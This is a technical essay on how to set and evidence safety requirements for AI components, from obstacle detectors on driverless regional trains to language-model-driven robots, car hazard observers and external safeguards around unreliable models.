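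The design would also produce many false alarms. If any one of the six channels reports an obstacle that isn't there, the train brakes. If each channel gave one false alarm per 100 hours, independently of the others, the train would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 17 hours. The Bremen model leaves out false alarms because it simulates only obstacles and degraded images, never a clear track. Tagiew points out that false alarms have to be much rarer than misses, since the track is nearly always clear and many trains can't release the emergency brake until they have stopped.

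Gleirscher and colleagues call the function "already certifiable today", but not under the European rail standards alone. They would assess the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, because the European standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a remedy only for random hardware faults, and a neural network's missed detections are not hardware faults. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) extend this conclusion to metros on open tracks in a longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, but they consider a convincing safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now. They know of no obstacle detector that is reliable enough above 120 km/h.

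### As good as the driver

safe.trAIn ran from January 2022 to March 2025 and dealt with regional passenger trains. The partners included Siemens, two Fraunhofer institutes, the standards body DIN and three TÜV companies, which test and certify technical products. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a talk on the project, gives the safety target as "overall as good as driver". The detector has to find people on the track, and also objects such as trees or cars that could injure passengers in a collision.

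The project expressed this target as a 1 percent probability of failure on demand, which it equated with one minus recall, so the detector must find at least 99 percent of obstacles. According to the final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, safety experts derived the figure from risk analyses with event trees, which are diagrams of an event's possible consequences. The report also gives 1 percent as a train driver's error probability, a figure from Hinzen's 1993 dissertation on human error in railways.

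Meller and colleagues chose a failure probability per demand because regional trains meet a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. They equate a failure probability of 1 percent with SIL 2. In the general industrial standard IEC 61508, SIL 2 for a rarely used function covers failure probabilities from 0.1 to 1 percent, so this target is also at the edge of its level. At one obstacle a year, a 1 percent miss rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, just outside the range for SIL 2 on railways.

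Both groups cite the same study, ATO-Risk, to support their different levels. Gleirscher and colleagues report that it recommended SIL 3 as the strictest level and described conditions in which a lower level might be enough. Meller and colleagues report that it confirmed SIL 2. Both accounts can be right if regional trains meet those conditions. However, Siemens Mobility led ATO-Risk and also contributed heavily to safe.trAIn, so its confirmation of SIL 2 is not independent.

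### How well drivers detect obstacles

Comparing a vision system with human drivers requires good data on the drivers. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) argues that authorities need performance targets to test vision systems against, because no such system will be 100 percent accurate. Tagiew collected the available measurements of the distance at which drivers notice objects. The last column of the table below shows how fast a train would still be travelling when it reached the object, under his assumptions that it starts at 130 km/h and brakes immediately at 1 m/s².

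| Object | Median detection distance | Speed on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 81 km/h |
| Passenger car, by day | 300 m | 96 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 103 km/h |
| Car or person, at night | Under 60 m | Over 124 km/h |

The train needs 652 metres to stop, so it will usually hit these obstacles even if the driver detects every one of them. Detection is still useful because the driver can sound the horn. A horn sounded 300 metres away gives people in a stalled car almost ten seconds to get out, compared with less than two seconds at 60 metres.

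A miss rate of 1 percent therefore means little unless the distance is also stated. The safe.trAIn project did write separate requirements for the distance at which the system must detect an object of a given size, brightness and reflectivity. Tagiew proposes a measure that combines a system's false alarms per hour with the distance by which it has detected a chosen share of obstacles.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and others have collected newer data than Hinzen's. Their simulator study, described in DLR's *ATO-Sense*, measured drivers' visual perception as a benchmark for automatic trains. The published data, DZSF's *Train Driver Performance Measurements in Simulator from ATO-Sense Project (ATOSenseData)*, contain 424 decisions by 25 drivers in one experiment and 287 by 18 drivers in another.

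The 424 decisions are a small sample for measuring a rare error. If drivers miss 1 percent of obstacles, a sample of that size will include about four misses, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4 percent. The drivers also made about 17 decisions each, far more than they would face in years of normal work, and people who expect an obstacle are probably quicker to notice one. A target based on simulator results may therefore be stricter than one based on drivers at work, which would be safer but no longer a fair comparison.

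### One obstacle in 10,000 hours

An invented example shows how far apart the two targets can be. Suppose a train meets one dangerous obstacle per 10,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour then permits

10⁻⁷ × 10,000 = 10⁻³ misses per obstacle

or one miss in 1,000 obstacles. A driver who misses one in 100 sets a target ten times looser, equivalent to 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. The gap depends on how often obstacles appear:

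| Time between obstacles | Permitted by 10⁻⁷ per hour | Misses per hour if the detector equals the driver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Bremen's assumption) | 1 in 830,000 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1,000,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ |

The two targets are equal when one obstacle appears per 100,000 hours. If obstacles are rarer than that, perhaps because the line is fenced, the comparison with the driver becomes the stricter target.

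Rarer obstacles allow a higher miss rate under the hourly target, but they also make evidence harder to collect. By the zero-failure rule, showing a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 obstacles without a miss. At one obstacle per 10,000 hours, a train would need 30 million hours to encounter that many. If obstacles were ten times rarer, 300 would be enough, but encountering them would still take 30 million hours. Showing the driver's miss rate of one in 100 takes about 300 obstacles however rare they are, or 3 million hours at one obstacle per 10,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need six years for the driver target and 60 for the hourly one.

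Neither test is practical in normal service, so engineers have to stage or simulate obstacles. Staging 300 obstacles on a test track is feasible, which is a strong argument for the driver target. If engineers want separate evidence for people and large objects, by day and by night, they need 300 for each of the four groups.

The driver target also depends much less than the hourly target on the channels failing independently. In a single Bremen module, the second channel could miss a quarter of the obstacles that the first misses, and the module would still miss only 1 percent of all obstacles. To meet the hourly target at two demands a day with six channels, the other five channels may all miss no more than about three in 100,000 of the obstacles that any one channel misses.

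Comparing the detector with a driver also avoids the need to estimate how often obstacles appear or how many people a collision would kill, because both are the same whoever watches the track. The hourly calculation needs both figures. The Bremen group assumes two demands a day, while Meller and colleagues put dangerous obstacles at less than one a year. At one a year, a single Bremen module would miss obstacles at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, close to the target without the other two modules. The two projects count different things, since Bremen includes degraded images, but such a large difference could determine whether a train needs two cameras or six.

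The hourly target has the advantage of limiting harm directly. Engineers can add the detector's hourly risk to the risk from brakes and signals, and a railway that builds a fence can count it towards meeting the target. A target based on comparison with the driver would let a detector miss one obstacle in 100 even on a line where people often trespass. It would also let the detector perform as poorly at night as a driver, although lidar provides its own light and could do better.

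A driver may not always be a suitable reference either. In *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation*, Braband expected many hazards of driverless operation to need an explicit risk analysis, because no rules or reference systems exist for them. For obstacle detection on an existing line, though, the driver target seems the better basis for a testable requirement, provided that it sets a distance and a miss rate for each type of obstacle and lighting condition. Engineers could then use the hourly calculation to identify lines with so many obstacles that matching the driver is not good enough.

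### What safe.trAIn built and could not show

The project built a prototype with cameras and lidar. It had one trained detector for the track, several for people and one for large obstacles, and its design also included a detection path without AI. The software combined their outputs by requiring agreement between sensors for some decisions and accepting a single sensor for others, to limit both misses and false alarms. The partners tested the prototype in a virtual test field, using computer-generated images and recordings of dummy people and cars from a railway site in Berlin.

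The project measured recall and precision (the share of reported obstacles that are real) for the whole system, but Meller and colleagues do not give the results in the final report. It is therefore unclear how close the prototype came to finding 99 percent of obstacles. They aimed only to show how a complete safety case could work, not to produce one.

For the safety argument, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness, and looked for evidence that the developers had dealt with each one. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, name four for which the project could not show this:

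- **Synthetic data.** Nobody had shown convincingly that results on artificial images carry over to real ones.
- **Rare cases.** The project lacked adequate methods for finding unusual situations within the operating domain and for recognizing unfamiliar ones during operation.
- **Uncertainty.** The project did not investigate whether developers had sufficiently reduced the different kinds of uncertainty in the model.
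- **Changing data.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed since training, but the project had not applied them to the train.

The first two directly undermine the 99 percent target. Engineers have to rely on artificial obstacles, and they can't yet show that 99 percent recall on those means 99 percent recall on the railway.

The link between the evidence and the integrity level is also missing. Zeller and Schnitzer explain that each concern needs a measurable threshold, but its effect on the safety of the whole train is often unclear, so experts have to choose the threshold by judgement. For instance, an engineer can measure the share of wrong labels without knowing what share is compatible with SIL 2. In the talk, Zeller asks about such measurements, "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?", and notes that no standard contains a generally accepted method for showing that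 AI meets a SIL.

Meller and colleagues reviewed more than 80 standards, drafts and other documents, and found that most had too little experience behind them to recommend methods for a particular SIL. They report that EN 50716, the current standard for railway software, expressly advises against using AI. The project therefore started two specifications of its own. *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025) presents them as a foundation for later standards. One defines terms and the other explains how to describe an operating domain, but neither gives a permitted miss rate.

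### How assessors and the industry have responded

The TÜV companies assessed safe.trAIn's concept and, according to Meller and colleagues, found the general approach plausible and easy to follow, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. This is encouraging but far from an approval. The assessors were project partners, and they evaluated the method for showing that the detector is safe without determining whether it is.

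Authorities are still working out what they would need for an approval. Tagiew's paper comes from the German rail authority's research centre but is explicitly not an official position. DLR's *ATO application scenarios* describes a project for the same centre that examines which tests an automatic train should have to pass. The project runs until April 2027 and is meant to produce a method, but not a final set of tests.

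Before assigning integrity levels to the functions of an automatic train, Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) identifies the railway's existing safety barriers, such as the equipment that stops a train from speeding, and estimates how well they would work without a driver. The new functions then have to provide only the protection that is still missing. Engineers can also count the protection from fences in this way, which the comparison with a driver does not allow.

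Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, write that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They argue that models with an accuracy of 80 to 99 percent do not meet the hourly failure rates that a SIL requires. That depends on how often a train encounters an obstacle. In the invented example, a detector that finds 99 percent of obstacles misses one per million hours, which is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

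AutomatedTrain, a newer project that also involves Siemens Mobility, has avoided the question for now. Meller and colleagues report that its obstacle detection uses no AI. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, limits the project to trains without passengers at up to 40 km/h and excludes level crossings. At that speed, a train braking at 1 m/s² stops within about 62 metres, less than a tenth of the distance it needs from 130 km/h.

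## Components built on general-purpose models

An obstacle detector on a train has one task, whereas a language model in a robot, a car or a clinical tool may get a different task every time someone speaks to it. The company that builds the machine also usually buys the model from a supplier. The acceptable-risk target stays the same, because people will tolerate no more injuries from a robot that understands speech than from one that doesn't, but the later steps become harder.

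### Hazards without a fixed task

Suppose the robot arm by the conveyor now follows spoken instructions. Someone might ask it to fetch a knife, hold a ladder or pass a hot pan. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that hazard analysis usually begins with a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and argues that this approach fails when users can create new behaviour by asking for it.

Part of the old analysis still applies because the arm has the same reach and top speed whatever the instruction. It is still a hazard if it moves at working speed while a person is within reach. The new hazards come from the objects and people involved. For example, handing a child a cup of bleach takes the same movements as handing over a cup of water.

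*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes repeating this part of the analysis for every command. A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, facts about the user such as age group, and the robot's abilities. It checks the task, the surroundings and the user for four categories of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), which gives 12 combinations. It also lists missing information that could affect the decision. If a command passes, the system writes a safety contract that a monitor can check while the robot works. But language models miss hazards when engineers use them to help with an analysis, and in this system no engineer reviews the result before the robot moves.

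Robot makers can't rely on the supplier for a list of hazards either. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found in September 2025 that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Some developers may have changed their frameworks since. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most advanced models. But even a thorough analysis by the supplier would not cover the hazards in a particular kitchen, such as hot pans.

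### Sixty-one successes in 100 episodes

Unlike a sign detector, whose answer is either right or wrong, a robot can clear a table in thousands of acceptable ways. Tests of such robots therefore mostly check whether the robot finished the task.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 episodes, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

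Engineers can't enter the other 39 percent in a fault tree as the probability of a dangerous failure. A robot that plays a wrong note on a toy piano fails, and so does one that spills too much water from a kettle. A robot that spills up to 5 percent of the kettle's water can still succeed, although in a real kitchen that water might be boiling and land on someone's hand. Two robots with the same score could therefore differ greatly in safety, as in this invented example:

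| Robot | Finished safely | Finished, but hurt someone | Failed harmlessly | Failed and hurt someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 6 | 31 | 8 |

Even A's record is weak evidence of safety. By the zero-failure rule, 100 episodes without an injury show only that the robot hurts someone in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. At a rate of 3 percent, a robot doing 20 tasks a day would injure someone about every two days.

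The score also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time in the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, while no model got any laundry into the washing machine. An owner can switch the robot to another task with a sentence, so it has no stable operational profile over which to average its failures.

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) comes closer to what a safety engineer needs. It checks separately whether the robot achieves the goal and whether it meets the safety conditions, and it includes requests that are unsafe in themselves. Some robots failed even after the model had correctly recognized the hazard, so a model's ability to recognize a hazard is poor evidence that the robot will avoid it.

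The quantitative risk norm seems a better way to state the requirement than a success rate. Its limits on injuries can cover all tasks together, so engineers don't have to define the correct way to do each one, such as clearing a table. They still have to estimate the injuries from tasks that nobody has requested yet.

### When the supplier changes the model

The robotics company XDOF tested models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots. The average success rate was 19.6 percent with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2 percent two months later with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Chinese technology news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that nine of the ten highest-ranked robot-control models in its index had come out in the previous three months.

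A more successful model is not necessarily safer, since it may carry a hot pan halfway across the kitchen before failing, where the old one never picked it up. Engineers therefore have to repeat the safety tests after each update. XDOF can run 480 trials a day, or about 29,000 in two months. If all of them passed safely, they would support a limit of about one dangerous event in 10,000 tasks, but the supplier might have replaced the model by then. A company that needs a stricter limit has to freeze the version it uses or rely on something other than the model for safety.

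The same model can also perform very differently in different systems. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. The requirement therefore has to apply to the whole trained component, including the instructions and tools the model receives.

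### A hazard observer for cars

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) sets numerical requirements for a vision-language model that runs alongside the car's main software. The model checks the road for scenes that ordinary detectors misread, such as traffic lights carried on a truck. When it reports an anomaly, a fail-safe system takes over.

Runwal and colleagues rate a missed hazard ASIL D and require a recall of at least 90 percent. They rate a false alarm ASIL B and require a precision of at least 80 percent, so at most one alarm in five may be false. These are the results of the best set-up for each kind of input:

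| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Required | 90% | 80% |
| Still images of road damage | 47.0% | 82.8% |
| Video of traffic hazards | 77.3% | 37.8% |

The paper concludes that the system meets the precision requirement and falls 13 points short on recall. But this conclusion uses the precision measured on still images and the recall measured on video, and no set-up met both requirements. The paper also says that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it reaches the required recall.

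The paper doesn't derive the two requirements from a risk target. A rough derivation could start from ISO 26262's hardware target for ASIL D, 10⁻⁸ per hour. If every missed hazard were dangerous, an observer that missed 10 percent of hazards would meet that target only if the car needed the observer less than once in ten million hours.

Precision is also an awkward measure here because it depends on how common hazards are. In the video test, 66 of 246 short windows contained a hazard, and the observer raised a false alarm in 84 of the other 180. If only one window in 1,000 contained a hazard, the same observer's precision would fall below 0.2 percent. A limit on false alarms per hour of uneventful driving would avoid this problem.

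Small changes to the set-up had large effects on recall. Compressing the model to 4-bit numbers lowered its recall on video from 77.3 to 10.6 percent, although on still images the 4-bit version did slightly better than an 8-bit one. Shortening the prompt lowered the 4-bit version's recall on still images from 47.0 to 5.7 percent. Engineers therefore have as much reason to repeat the tests after changing the prompt as after changing the model.

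### Dividing a failure allowance over time

A robot or clinical assistant makes many decisions in a row, and each is another chance to fail. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that estimates the risk from three sources (the datasets, the hardware and the model) and intervenes when one of them exceeds its risk budget. Suppose engineers permit a probability δ that any source exceeds its budget at any of the next T steps. In the simplest version, they divide it equally:

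allowance for each source at each step = δ / (3T)

If δ is 1 percent and T is 100, the allowance is 0.01 / 300, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

This division is valid even if the events are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. But the allowance shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. For a robot that makes one decision a second during an eight-hour shift, it is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

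The theorem guarantees the 1 percent limit only if the monitor's probability estimates are accurate enough and an intervention is always available that keeps them within the allowance. In the first example, each estimate plus its possible error must stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Checking that by counting would take about 90,000 trials in which no budget was exceeded. Banerjee and Raju also assume nobody can observe the true risks directly during operation. They prove 28 theorems under various conditions but have not tested the system experimentally. Ravichandran and colleagues, who also divide the permitted risk for a robot with a vision-language model, did test their scheme, but only in simulation.

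Banerjee and Raju illustrate the idea with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies that no special monitoring is needed and cites no source. The monitor had assigned a 96 percent probability to a cautious answer, so it flags this one. The monitor then attributes the problem to the datasets, turns off a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

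All the numbers are illustrative. If the 96 percent were accurate, the monitor would also flag one in 25 answers during normal operation. It never determines whether the advice was wrong, so the example does not show how to derive a permitted rate of harmful advice.

### A safeguard outside the model, or a requirement on it

In February 2025, Hong and colleagues proposed treating the language model as an unreliable component and using STPA to decide where to place safeguards around it. For each hazard in their trail-recommendation app, they looked for ways to prevent it, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause harm, or reduce the harm. They then applied STPA to the safeguards and found that nobody was assigned to check the monitoring dashboard, and that developers might upgrade the model without testing how the new version worked with the rest of the app.

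They worked out safeguards for only three hazards: poor personalization, a lack of monitoring and no way for users to withdraw consent. Recommending a trail in hazardous conditions, which could kill a walker, was not among them. An ordinary program could compare each recommendation with a list of closed trails and block any match. Suppose the model recommends a closed trail in one request out of 50, and the program overlooks one closed trail in 1,000. If the two errors are unrelated, a closed trail reaches the user in one request out of 50,000. If an update made the model recommend closed trails every time, the program would still limit the rate to about one in 1,000. Engineers could therefore meet a limit of one in 1,000 without any evidence about the model.

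Robot designers have long used this approach. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a thoroughly checked controller can override a more capable but less trusted one. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) describes a method that limits a robot's behaviour whatever its language model outputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that driving software trained end to end will probably need such limits too, because the public evidence for its safety is mainly benchmark results.

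The case for a requirement on the model is that simple safeguards can't recognize every danger. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that existing safeguards work with distances and speeds, and weren't designed to detect when a model misunderstands a direction or reports an object that isn't there. For example, a speed limiter can't distinguish bleach from water, and a program that checks a clinical assistant's doses against a table can't check every sentence the assistant writes.

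One answer is to use a second general-purpose model as the safeguard. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) explains that this is attractive because vision-language models can take more context into account than fixed rules can. But the second model needs its own requirement and evidence. The observer that Runwal and colleagues tested missed 23 percent of the hazards on video.

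The two models may also come from the same base model. The observer uses Cosmos-Reason1, which Nvidia developed from Qwen2.5-VL. A car maker could buy a driving model with a different name and not realize that it also came from Qwen2.5-VL. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) notes that engineers have to verify that the two channels are diverse before they lower the ASIL of each. Two channels built on the same base model would lack that diversity.

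Suppose the driving model misjudges 10 scenes in every 10,000. An independent observer model that misses 23 percent of these errors would leave 2.3 undetected. If shared training made the observer miss 90 percent, nine would go undetected. A simple first check is to ask each supplier which base model it used, although models with different bases may still have learned from similar data.

Where a simple external safeguard can prevent the harm, the strict requirement is better placed on the safeguard than on the model, because the evidence for the safeguard remains valid when the supplier changes the model. Where no simple safeguard exists, engineers can still restrict what the machine can do. If the bleach is in a locked cupboard that the robot can't open, engineers don't need to set a limit on how often the robot may mistake it for water.
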